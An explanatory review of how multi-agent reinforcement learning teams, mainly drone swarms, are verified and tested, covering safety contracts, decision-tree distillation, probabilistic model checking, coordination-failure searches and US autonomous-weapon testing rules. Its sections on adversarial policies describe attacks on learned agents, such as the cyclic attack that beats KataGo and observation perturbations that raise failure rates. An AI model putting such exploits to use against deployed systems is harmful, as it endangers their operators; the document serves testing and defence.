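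An engineer may instead receive a team already trained by somebody else. The engineer can then infer a candidate guarantee from recorded flights, such as never advancing more than 0.9 metres per step, and use a verifier to check whether the network satisfies it for every input in a stated range. The guarantee in the line example concerns a single decision, which is the kind of property that current verifiers handle best. If both networks pass, the engineer can complete the team proof with simple arithmetic.

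Brorholt and colleagues note that finding guarantees is much simpler when the components are fixed, as they are here. But a trained network may not satisfy any guarantee that is strong enough for the proof. Suppose each drone's network outputs an advance of 2 centimetres when it should stop. The drones then close by 4 centimetres per step and, if they start 1 metre apart, touch after 25 steps. The verifier would rightly reject the guarantee that each drone stops, and the engineer would have to retrain the networks or add a filter that rounds small advances down to zero.

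| When the contract comes in | What makes an agent keep its promise | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| During training | training, followed by a check of the finished policy | the policy fails the check, or tests take the place of a proof |
| During operation | a filter that removes forbidden actions | the filter's model is wrong, or a partner has no filter |
| After training | the policy's existing behaviour | the policy keeps no promise strong enough to protect the team |

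### Who writes the contract, and what it can leave out

People still supply the most important parts of a contract. Brorholt and colleagues wrote the guarantees by hand and described finding them as "an art". Adalat and colleagues' program searches for combinations of promises, but people chose the facts that can appear in a promise, such as whether a holder has left its plate. Klukas and Neary take the automaton for the whole task as given, so their agents can find new ways to carry out its events but cannot add events to it.

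A safety contract can cover strategies that nobody foresaw, because it restricts actions without specifying a strategy. Drones that stop when they come within 3 metres of each other could learn to divide up a field or to take turns, and the proof would hold in both cases. The same contract might rule out a better strategy, such as flying in formation 2 metres apart. Adalat and colleagues prove that their method can recover the best safe team policy only if at least one certified contract permits it.

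A contract can also prevent collisions but leave the task unfinished. The two drones on the line may stop 1 metre apart and stay there forever, because the contract requires neither to give way.

Opponents are harder to cover with a contract because they make no promises. In hide-and-seek, it would have seemed reasonable to assume that seekers could enter a fort only by using a ramp at its wall, until they learned to ride on boxes. Physical limits, such as an enemy drone's top speed, are safer to assume. Even then, an opponent can exploit what a drone has promised to do. If a drone must stop whenever another is within 3 metres, an enemy can block its path by hovering 2.9 metres ahead.

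## Replacing neural policies with simpler models that can be checked

An assume-guarantee contract still requires checking each neural network, which may be too slow or inconclusive. An engineer can instead train a simpler model to imitate the network, a technique called distillation, and verify the simpler model. The proof covers the drone's policy if the simpler model flies the drone, but if the original network does, the proof is useful only to the extent that the two behave alike.

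### Turning a network into a decision tree

A *decision tree* picks an action by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs, such as whether the nearest drone is within 3 metres. Each path from the first test to an action is a short list of inequalities, which existing solvers handle well.

The obvious way to build a tree is to fit it to a network's recorded decisions, but Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy affects which states it encounters. A tree that makes one mistake may enter situations that the recordings never covered, and then make more mistakes.

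*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network policy. The network plays first, and VIPER fits a tree to its actions. In each later round, the latest tree plays, and VIPER labels every state the tree reaches with the action the network would have taken, then fits a new tree to all the examples so far. At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree.

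VIPER also concentrates on states where a mistake is costly. It draws each recorded state for training with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where V(s) is the network's expected return from state s, and min Q(s, a) is the expected return if the worst available action comes first. Suppose a drone over open ground has an expected return of 50, or 49 after the worst move, while beside a mast the figures are 50 and −100. VIPER would draw the state beside the mast 150 times as often. In the video game Pong, a perfect score took a tree of 769 nodes with VIPER and 7,967 with an older method that treats all mistakes alike.

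Bastani and colleagues also trained a decision tree to play a simplified Pong, in which a paddle must keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. The tree had only 31 nodes and played perfectly in 50 test games, but a solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss. The researchers added one question at the top of the tree, then proved in under five seconds that the repaired tree never loses. The original network did not make this mistake, so a tree can fail where its network succeeds. The reverse can presumably happen too, and the original network may have had different faults that nobody could find.

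### Trees for teams

Distilling each team member separately can lose the team's coordination. In *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared two ways of extending VIPER to teams. The simpler one, IVIPER, trains each agent's decision tree while the other agents still run their networks. The other, MAVIPER, grows all the trees together, one level at a time. Before adding a level, it predicts what the teammates' finished trees would do and discards examples in which too few of the trees would match their networks.

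In one task, two defenders had to cover two targets while an adversary tried to work out which was genuine. With MAVIPER, each defender usually based its decisions on a different target, while with IVIPER both relied mostly on the position of the genuine one. Averaged over a range of opponents, MAVIPER's defenders succeeded 77 per cent of the time and IVIPER's 33 per cent.

Milani and colleagues limited the trees to six levels so that people could read them, and intended the trees to be used in place of the networks. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that VIPER often produces trees too deep for people to follow, though a computer can follow them.

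### Computing the probability of a collision

Some chance of failure is unavoidable, so engineers often want to bound it. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates that chance from a model instead of estimating it from test flights. Once every agent's policy is fixed, the team and its environment form a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a probability for each possible move between them.

Suppose two drones are either "apart" or "close". From "apart", at each step, they stay apart with probability 0.8, finish their mission with probability 0.1 and become close with probability 0.1. From "close", they collide with probability 0.01 and otherwise move apart. Let a and c be the probabilities of an eventual collision from the two states. Then

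a = 0.8a + 0.1c and c = 0.01 + 0.99a,

which gives a = 0.0099. The drones therefore satisfy the property "the probability of collision is at most 1 per cent". In probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), the usual language for such properties, it reads

P≤0.01 [F collision],

where F means "eventually". A model checker solves equations like these for up to millions of states.

The answer is exact for the model but depends on the model's probabilities. If the chance of a collision from "close" were 0.011 instead of 0.01, the total would be 1.09 per cent and the property would fail.

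### From networks to a verdict in four stages

Farooq and Iqbal combined distillation with model checking to verify the communicating drones they had trained. The drones search a 20 × 20 grid for three stationary targets. Each moves at most one cell per step, for up to 200 steps, and sends its learned codes to drones within eight cells.

In the first stage, Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 input features that describe positions, messages and progress on the task, because trees fitted to the drones' raw observations matched the networks in only 78.2 per cent of decisions.

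In the second stage they fitted a tree to 100,000 recorded decisions for each drone. Agreement on new examples rose to 97.9 per cent for teams of five and was 96.8 per cent for teams of seven. Unlike VIPER, this procedure collects no further examples from flights controlled by the trees, and it gives every decision equal weight, so a wrong move over open ground counts as much as one beside another drone.

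In the third stage, a program translates the trees into the input language of PRISM, a widely used model checker. Every question in the trees has to use whole numbers, so "distance at most 3.5" becomes "squared distance at most 12". To allow for the trees' errors, the model sometimes replaces a tree's chosen action with a random one. At each leaf (an end point of a tree), this happens in about 6 per cent of cases on average.

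A joint model of all the drones would be too large, so the fourth stage checks collisions in pairs and adds up the results:

P(any collision) ≤ Σ P(drones i and j collide), summed over all pairs.

The probability of any collision in the team is at most the sum of the collision probabilities for each pair of drones. This is the *union bound*, and it holds even if the collisions are related. Five drones form 10 pairs and seven form 21. But the drones in a pair also react to the rest of the team. Farooq and Iqbal used 1,000 recorded flights to estimate how the other drones move, sorting the situations into 48 kinds by location, number of neighbours and distance. These estimates are statistical averages, whereas a formal contract would set limits that each drone must provably respect.

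For seven drones, the pairwise probabilities added up to 0.41 per cent, compared with 0.38 per cent in simulation. Verification took 52 minutes for five drones and 3 hours 46 minutes for seven.

### Results and their consistency

Farooq and Iqbal report that the five-drone team satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five safety properties. They also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes and compared six of the properties.

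| Property | Required | Tree model | Networks in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Always keeping minimum separation | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing at least one target | at least 95% | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| Capturing all targets within 200 steps | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

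The networks did slightly better on all six, perhaps because the tree model includes random errors. The second failed property, which is not in the table, required the drones to take on different roles. It reached 68.8 per cent, below the required 75.

Some of the reported results are inconsistent. A separate property, reported as satisfied, requires the team to capture at least three targets with a probability of at least 70 per cent. There are only three targets, so this means capturing all of them, but the probability of doing so over the same 200 steps is listed in the table as 43.8 per cent. The correct count may therefore be 15 or 17 instead of 16.

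The separation figure is also doubtful. Farooq and Iqbal place the drones at random and give two cells as an example of a minimum separation. With five drones in different cells, some pair would start closer than that in about 17 per cent of flights, so the team could not keep its separation in 97 per cent of flights. Any given pair would start too close in only 1.9 per cent of flights, so the reported figures may describe one pair instead of the whole team.

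It is also unclear what the pairwise models contain. Farooq and Iqbal report about 160,000 reachable states for each, but there are already 159,600 ways to place two drones in different starting cells, without counting messages, captured targets or time.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Even if all these figures were right, the calculation would apply to the trees and the estimated neighbours. Agreement of 97.9 per cent sounds close, but a flight involves many decisions. If disagreements were independent, the chance that a drone's tree and network agreed at all 200 steps would be

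0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014,

or about 1.4 per cent. Five drones would have about 21 disagreements in a full-length flight. Farooq and Iqbal found that disagreements cluster in crowded areas and that only 7 per cent occur within two cells of another drone. That is reassuring, but it still amounts to one or two per full-length flight in the places where a wrong move could cause a collision.

They also derive a worst-case limit on the networks' failure probability, which is the trees' failure probability plus the number of steps times the rate at which the two disagree. For these drones the limit is about 4.2, which they acknowledge is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

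The evidence about the networks therefore comes from the simulation and does not depend on the trees. A collision rate of 0.2 per cent in 10,000 episodes is about 20 collisions, which gives the rate a margin of error of about 0.09 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rate is below 1 per cent for episodes like those simulated.

The allowance for errors in the neighbour model contains a plain mistake. Farooq and Iqbal assume that each pairwise probability could be off by up to 0.08 percentage points. For seven drones, that gives

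21 × 0.08 = 1.68 percentage points,

and they write that the total stays well below the 1 per cent threshold. Added to their estimate of 0.41 per cent, it comes to 2.09 per cent, more than twice the threshold. The assumption may be too pessimistic, since 0.08 points was how much the collision probability for the whole team changed when they halved the calibration data. But such a test does not establish a worst case either, so the proof has no reliable error margin.

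Larger teams make the union bound less useful. For ten drones, adding 0.03 per cent for each of the 45 pairs gives a bound of 1.35 per cent. Farooq and Iqbal describe this as approaching the threshold, which it already exceeds. The team might still be safe, because the bound can overstate the risk, but this method could not show that.

Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that their estimates are provably conservative. They suggest replacing each estimated probability with a range, which they expect would raise the five-drone collision bound from 0.3 to about 0.8 per cent. The same proportional increase would raise the seven-drone bound to about 1.1 per cent. They note that the grid is simpler than real flight, that teams larger than seven or eight need another way of dividing the problem, and that the results assume randomly placed drones. A team launched from one crowded spot could behave differently.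 They also recommend monitoring the drones during operation.

The method is still useful for finding faults. An engineer can change the starting positions in the model and check it again without new training, or trace which of a tree's questions lead towards a collision. For this purpose, Farooq and Iqbal extract parts of 8 to 15 nodes, which a person can read. An engineer could also use the trees instead of the networks in flight, as Milani and colleagues intended for theirs. Disagreement between the trees and the networks would then no longer affect safety, but the engineer would still need to replace the estimates of the neighbours' behaviour with something provable.

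### Querying the networks directly

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that model-checks a trained network's policy directly, without building a simpler imitation. From the starting state, the tool uses the network to choose an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until no more appear. A model checker then analyses the resulting Markov chain. The tool treats the network as a black box, so the network's size and design hardly matter, but the number of reachable states does.

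Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) extended this approach to teams in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods*, although Farooq and Iqbal later described the approach as limited to single agents. The team version gives every agent its own observation at each state and combines the chosen actions. In a simulated factory with four agents, the full model had 10.3 million states and over 2 billion transitions, too many for the model checker's memory. Only about 11,600 states were reachable under the trained policies. The team finished all its jobs with probability 0.58, and two machines tried to work on the same job with probability 0.22.

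The method can also include an attacker. When Gross and colleagues added small misleading changes to the factory agents' observations, the probability of running out of money rose from 0.4 per cent to 10 per cent. A second network, trained to clean the observations, brought it back to 0.4 per cent. In another task, where three agents shared forks at a table, the same kind of defence made failure certain even without an attack. These results cover only one way of generating misleading observations, not every possible change of that size.

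The number of agents does not reliably predict whether the method will work. In a task where all agents could act at once, the method reached its limit at 18 agents. Gross (2025), in *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking*, handled more than 100 agents in a simple game where they took turns, but the check of a full Pokémon battle between two agents did not finish within 24 hours. In a small game with three agents, the check took 47 seconds and found a 36 per cent chance of collision.

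Farooq and Iqbal's drones would be difficult to check this way because they can start anywhere. Five drones have about 10 trillion combinations of starting cells, and a direct check would have to follow the flight from each combination. The drones' networks also have memory, while the team version of COOL-MC assumes that each agent acts only on its current observation. Including the networks' hidden states could make the number of reachable states far larger.

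## Searching for coordination failures and exploitable behaviour

When a team has too many states for a proof, an engineer can still search for situations in which it fails. Random test flights rarely reveal failures in a well-trained team, so researchers steer the search towards situations where failure is more likely. If an opponent might exploit the team, the engineer can train one to do so. Team members might also fail to coordinate when nobody interferes, and the engineer then has to find the starting conditions that cause the failure.

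### Training an opponent against a frozen policy

An *adversarial policy* is a policy trained to make one particular agent, the victim, perform badly. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained such policies for simulated contests between two robots. They froze the victim's network so that it could no longer learn, which leaves the attacker with a single-agent problem:

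T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b), with b drawn from π(b | s).

Here s is the state, a is the attacker's action, b is the victim's action and π is the victim's frozen policy. T gives the probabilities of the next state in the two-player game, and T′ gives them in the single-player problem the attacker faces. The attacker does not need the victim's weights, because an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can learn by playing against the victim.

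In one contest, a humanoid runner had to cross a finish line while a blocker tried to stop it. A blocker trained by self-play won 47 per cent of games. An adversarial blocker won 86 per cent after less than 3 per cent as much training as the runner. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's observation of its opponent's position with a fixed value. The runner then beat the adversary in 99 per cent of games, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. The adversary had therefore won by affecting what the runner observed rather than by physically blocking it. Blockers that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games, so unfamiliar behaviour alone was not enough to defeat the runner.

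The attack was less effective in a sumo contest, where an agent loses if it falls over. The adversaries there did worse than ordinary opponents against two of the three victims.

When Gleave and colleagues retrained the runner against a mixture of the adversary and the ordinary blocker, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10 per cent. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first one had. It used a different method, lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

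To test a drone team, the engineer would freeze all the team's networks and train the enemy drones against them. Training a hostile teammate would reveal less, because a partner can sabotage a cooperative task, so even the best possible policy may be exploitable. Gleave and colleagues kept to games with a winner and a loser for this reason.

### Attacks on Go programs

The robots in these contests were not especially skilled, so their weaknesses might have come from poor play. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much it searches before each move.

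Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo's network playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules. The researchers added a rule against such passes and trained a second adversary, which let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. This *cyclic* attack won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best human players. At ten million visits, the attack still won 36 of 50 games.

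The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, often until one move before. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games from cyclic positions. The original adversary soon won almost no games, but further training raised its win rate back to 47 per cent at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested a later version of this defence and two others. The table shows how often newly trained adversaries won at 65,536 visits.

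| Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| Starting some self-play games from cyclic positions (KataGo's network of May 2024) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training an adversary, then retraining KataGo against it | 42% |
| Replacing KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, another type of network | 78% |

The first two defences stopped the attacks they trained against but failed against new variants, such as a ring with a different shape or different stones inside it. A person can easily handle these variations, but KataGo's training did not carry over from one to the next. Changing the type of network did not help either, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program only plays an opponent with the same blind spots.

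The defences did make attacks require more computation. One adversary needed less than 5 per cent of the computation spent on the nine-round version of KataGo and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. The latest network tested dates from May 2024, so these tests do not show whether current KataGo networks are still vulnerable.

Training an adversary takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that takes less. It searches directly for a varied set of game situations that a policy handles badly, without training an opponent.

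### Disagreement between teammates

A team can also fail without an opponent or tampering. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines a *coordination failure* as a failure caused by incompatible choices among the agents, rather than by one agent's inability to act well by itself. For example, two drones may dodge into each other.

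Their method, DisQ, selects starting states that are worth testing. It applies to teams in which each agent has its own estimate Qᵢ(oᵢ, a) of the return it can expect if it observes oᵢ and takes action a. Because all the agents receive the same reward, their estimates for the same situation should be similar. DisQ takes each agent's highest estimate,

Vᵢ(s) = max Qᵢ(oᵢ, a), over agent i's actions a,

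and adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

D(s) = Σ |Vᵢ(s) − Vⱼ(s)|, summed over i < j.

If three drones expect returns of 50, 48 and 20, the pairwise differences give D = 2 + 30 + 28 = 60. A state has a *Q-value gap* if D(s) exceeds a threshold λ. To set λ, the tester runs 25 episodes and picks the value that D falls below in 90 per cent of their starting states. DisQ then runs roughly one candidate in ten. Because λ is estimated from only 25 episodes, that share can vary from about 4 to 25 per cent.

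Calculating D takes one pass through each agent's network and no simulation. But a gap between the agents' return estimates does not always mean that their policies conflict. A drone that detects an obstacle hidden from its partner should estimate a lower return.

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ on four tasks. In Simple Spread, two to six agents must cover a set of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent can send messages but not move, and the other must go to the correct landmark. In Coin Collector, two agents gather coins on a grid. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies and a wizard heals it. They trained each team both with parameters shared among the agents, which they call "centralized" training, and with a separate network for each agent, which they call "decentralized" training.

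The researchers compared random selection of starting states with a genetic search, which repeatedly combines and slightly alters the two starting states that led to the lowest rewards. They tested each method with and without DisQ, using 25 runs of 1,000 candidates each. An episode counted as a failure if its reward fell within the lowest 5 per cent of random tests of the same team. Random testing therefore has a failure rate of about 5 per cent, or slightly more where many episodes have the same reward.

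In the table, each cell gives the percentage of executed episodes that failed, first for a shared network and then for separate networks.

| Task (agents) | Random | Random with DisQ | Genetic | Genetic with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector (2) | 8.6 / 5.6 | 13.2 / 5.2 | 15.3 / 6.7 | 25.0 / 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies (2) | 5.2 / 5.9 | 4.6 / 5.9 | 5.7 / 6.4 | 5.2 / 5.5 |
| Speaker Listener (2) | 5.0 / 5.0 | 10.9 / 11.4 | 8.0 / 10.8 | 18.2 / 22.7 |
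| Simple Spread (2) | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 15.0 | 7.6 / 20.3 |
| Simple Spread (3) | 5.0 / 5.0 | 3.4 / 8.4 | 20.7 / 13.0 | 5.9 / 11.7 |
| Simple Spread (4) | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.0 / 7.6 | 27.2 / 10.8 | 26.4 / 15.0 |
| Simple Spread (5) | 5.0 / 5.0 | 6.8 / 6.6 | 19.2 / 16.3 | 22.0 / 14.3 |
| Simple Spread (6) | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 6.9 | 5.2 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 6.7 |

Adding DisQ to random testing raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 settings, with statistically significant increases in 10. Adding it to the genetic search raised the rate in only eight, so the paper's claim that DisQ improves both kinds of search in most settings is too strong for failure rates. The paper's summary also gives 36.2 per cent as the largest fall in average reward, but its results include a fall of 57.0 per cent, for Speaker Listener with separate networks.

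DisQ saves time by running fewer episodes, but it does not find more failures from the same candidates. In Speaker Listener with separate networks, the genetic search found 2,691 failures in 25,000 episodes without DisQ and 1,008 in 4,444 with it. In every setting, both searches found fewer failures in total with DisQ. DisQ would help an engineer mainly when episodes are slow to simulate, since the time saved could go towards checking more candidates.

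### Where DisQ does not help

DisQ made no practical difference in Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, compared with 7.0 per cent in two-agent Simple Spread. Most failures had no gap at any step, so checking for gaps throughout the episode would not have found them either.

Even where DisQ works, it misses most failures. In two-agent Simple Spread with separate networks, 22 per cent of failures had a gap at the start, 59 per cent developed one later and 18 per cent never had one. Monitoring the gap during an episode would catch more failures, but 38 per cent of episodes that did not fail also had a gap at some point. With a shared network, monitoring would be nearly useless, because gaps appeared in 26 per cent of failures and 25 per cent of other episodes.

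The value estimates also have to be accurate. When Gross and colleagues tested a shared network after a tenth of its training, random testing with DisQ had a failure rate of 2.7 per cent, about half the baseline rate. DisQ's advantage also shrank as individual rewards made up more of the total reward, and it practically disappeared when they exceeded 90 per cent.

Many teams cannot use DisQ. Some training methods produce only action probabilities, which do not show an agent's expected return. Others train a critic, but usually one shared by all agents, which gives no separate estimates to compare.

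Defining failure as low reward is another weakness, because low reward can result from either miscoordination or one agent playing badly. Gross and colleagues checked how often low rewards coincided with visible coordination problems. In Simple Spread, agents with separate networks collided in 47.6 per cent of failures and 21.7 per cent of other episodes. For agents with a shared network, the figures were 22.1 and 15.9 per cent.

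In Speaker Listener, the listener ended up nearest a wrong landmark in about 99 per cent of failures, but also in about 64 per cent of other episodes. The rate over all episodes was roughly 66 per cent. The standard version of the task has three landmarks, so a listener that ignored every message would end up at a wrong one about two-thirds of the time. These teams may never have learned to communicate, even though DisQ gave its clearest improvement in this task.

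Gross and colleagues also use the gap between the agents' estimates to explain why an episode failed, but one of their two examples suggests otherwise. The estimates differed by 4.5, but both were around −40, while the team scored −83. The agents' shared error was much larger than their disagreement, though part of that error may come from discounting, which affects the estimates but not the reported score.

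### Searching for varied failures

A search can also waste effort by finding the same failure repeatedly. MASTest (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is designed to avoid this. According to *FairTest* (2026), MASTest keeps a collection of test cases and creates new ones by changing agents' actions at critical states. It chooses which cases to develop further based on how much they differ in individual and team behaviour, whether they led to failures, and how often the team has already visited their states.

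Research on single agents supports the emphasis on variety. In *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), a search for varied failures as well as likely ones found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures in one driving task and 40 per cent more in another. Gross and colleagues' reward threshold cannot distinguish between types of failure, so their results do not show how varied DisQ's failures are.

MASTest can assess how different an episode is only after running it, while DisQ does so beforehand. MASTest also changes agents' actions, which can take a team into states that its own policies would never reach. A failure there may matter if a gust or a faulty motor could have the same effect, but it isn't evidence that the undisturbed team would fail. Gross and colleagues did not compare the two methods experimentally.

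### When a search finds nothing

If a random search finds no failures, the number of episodes puts a likely upper limit on the failure rate under the conditions sampled. A guided search gives no such limit, because it deliberately picks unusual situations. For the same reason, DisQ's 22.7 per cent failure rate in Speaker Listener does not mean that the team fails that often in normal use.

A guided search may also fail only because it was weak. In the nine-round defence of KataGo, three adversaries did fairly poorly against the versions they had trained to beat, which could have suggested that those versions were robust. But the final adversary beat every version, and Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training. Wang and colleagues likewise note that, as far as they knew, no one had exploited KataGo's weaknesses, even though many enthusiasts and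 professionals had used it since 2019. An engineer can get some idea of a search's strength by planting a known fault in the team and checking whether the search finds it.

Even a strong search covers only the partners it includes, and DisQ's tests always used agents that had trained together. If two drones with opposite dodging conventions meet head-on, each drone's estimate is still based on its old partner, so both estimates may predict a safe pass and a high return. D would then be close to zero, and DisQ would skip the case even though the drones are about to crash. To find this failure, the engineer has to run the two drones together, as in cross-play.

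## Learned team policies on real drones and in military test programmes

Researchers have done most of their proofs and failure searches in simulators. Real flight adds motor delays, weakening batteries and airflow from neighbouring drones' rotors. Learned policies have flown on real aircraft, and armed forces are preparing to use swarms, but only some of the public evidence concerns aircraft that learned to work as a team.

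### Luring and intercepting

In *Learning cooperative strategies for drone swarms using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Llanes, Williams and colleagues (2026) studied a team of evaders that must reach a goal at low speed without colliding with the pursuers defending it. The pursuers can manoeuvre harder, so a lone evader has trouble getting past a lone pursuer. With an ally, an evader can lead two pursuers into a collision with each other.

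The researchers trained the policy with multi-agent proximal policy optimisation, which uses a critic and limits how far each update can change the policy. They varied the size of both teams to see how the learned strategy changed, and demonstrated the policy on real hardware. Luring requires an ally and at least two pursuers, so it cannot appear in a one-against-one chase. An extra pursuer may survive the collision and continue the chase.

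Llanes and colleagues call luring their proposed strategy, so it didn't surprise its designers. It could still be emergent in the sense that they didn't specify it. The evaders' stated objective is to reach the goal and stay clear of pursuers, and making the pursuers crash into each other is only a means to that end. If the reward also included a bonus for such crashes, the designers would have specified the strategy.

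Luring also depends on how the pursuers behave. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three simulated pursuers learned to avoid crashing into each other while chasing one agile evader. In one chase, one pursuer sped up to make the first attempt, while the other two approached more slowly and waited for a second chance. In another, the evader slipped past all three, but one quickly turned and caught it. Evaders that had learned to lure careless pursuers would probably do much worse against pursuers that stagger their attempts. An engineer could test this by running those evaders against these pursuers, as in cross-play.

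A hardware demonstration shows that a learned strategy can work in the air, but a few flights give little evidence of how often it fails. Other experiments with real drones cover only part of the problem. Pasumarti and colleagues trained racing drones through competition and flew them in reality, but each drone raced for itself. Phillips and colleagues flew eight drones outdoors with an onboard collision check, but the check did not involve a learned policy.

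### A learned pilot in a fighter

The best-known military test of learned control put software in control of a single aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 fighter modified for testing experimental flight software. The test was part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA announced in April 2024 that the programme had flown 21 tests between December 2022 and September 2023, including dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Over those flights, the engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots on board could switch off the learned software, but did not need to during the dogfights.

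These flights are evidence that engineers can quickly revise and fly a learned pilot while a person stands by to take over. The X-62A had no learned partner to coordinate with, so the flights provide no evidence about teams.

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements programme aims to develop software for several aircraft fighting together beyond visual range, and planned to start with crewed F-16s. Safety pilots would be less straightforward to use with a team. If a pilot took over one of four aircraft, the software flying the other three would suddenly have a human teammate, who may follow different conventions from the software it trained with. The engineers would therefore need to test how the other aircraft respond when a pilot takes over, including in the middle of a manoeuvre.

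### Swarms and autonomous weapons

According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, the defence company Anduril says its Altius drones can track targets and coordinate attacks under one person's command. This does not establish that the drones learned to act as a team, because engineers could write such behaviour by hand, as programmers did for simulated flocks in 1987. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still decides whether an Altius attacks.

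In June 2026, a Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. But NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* also describes a revision of US targeting doctrine, approved in April, that says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". Just Security wrote in July that it knew of no reports that the United States had deployed offensive weapons of that kind.

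The published proofs for several neural networks concern small simulated teams, and none of them covers a swarm in service.

The Pentagon is also reorganising how it buys and tests autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare for a new autonomous warfare command by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* identifies an office for unmanned systems as the body to watch for developmental testing, and a joint task force as the one to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The task force would then test weapons it also has to deploy, which makes an outside evaluator more important. The Army has ordered faster work on autonomous weapons and vehicles, to be fielded by the 2028 fiscal year.

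### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules for testing autonomous weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The rules also cover non-lethal force, so they would probably apply to military drones that chose their own targets and caught them in nets. They do not apply to unarmed aircraft, such as drones photographing a field.

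The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, which put the deadline at 3 September. In late July, Just Security still described the update as pending. The requirements below are from the January 2023 version, and the update may change them.

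Before fielding a weapon, the department must verify its hardware and software and test it under realistic conditions. The tests must include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" and give sufficient confidence that the weapon will function as expected against adversaries who adapt, and that it will complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't do so, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. Developers must also demonstrate that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

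Testing continues after the first operational tests. When developers change the weapon, testers must check that its critical safety features still work. They must also look for new *operating states*, meaning new values of the variables that describe the system's status, and test each one. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. The military branch that owns the weapon must also monitor it for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

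Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. They need new approval if their algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. Some weapons that defend bases or vehicles under an operator's supervision are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive approval in urgent cases. The testing requirements still apply in both cases.

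The directive does not require formal proofs. According to its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, but makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If the threshold were one unintended engagement per thousand flights, about 3,000 independent test flights with no such engagements would give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was lower, but only for the kinds of flight tested.

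### How far a co-trained team could comply

The limits on time and area are probably the easiest requirement to meet, because they apply to each drone separately. An engineer can add a filter that turns a drone back at a boundary or ends its attack when the time runs out, whatever its neural network outputs. The filter must allow for wind and position errors. It also needs testing on the whole team, because six drones turning back at once could fly into each other.

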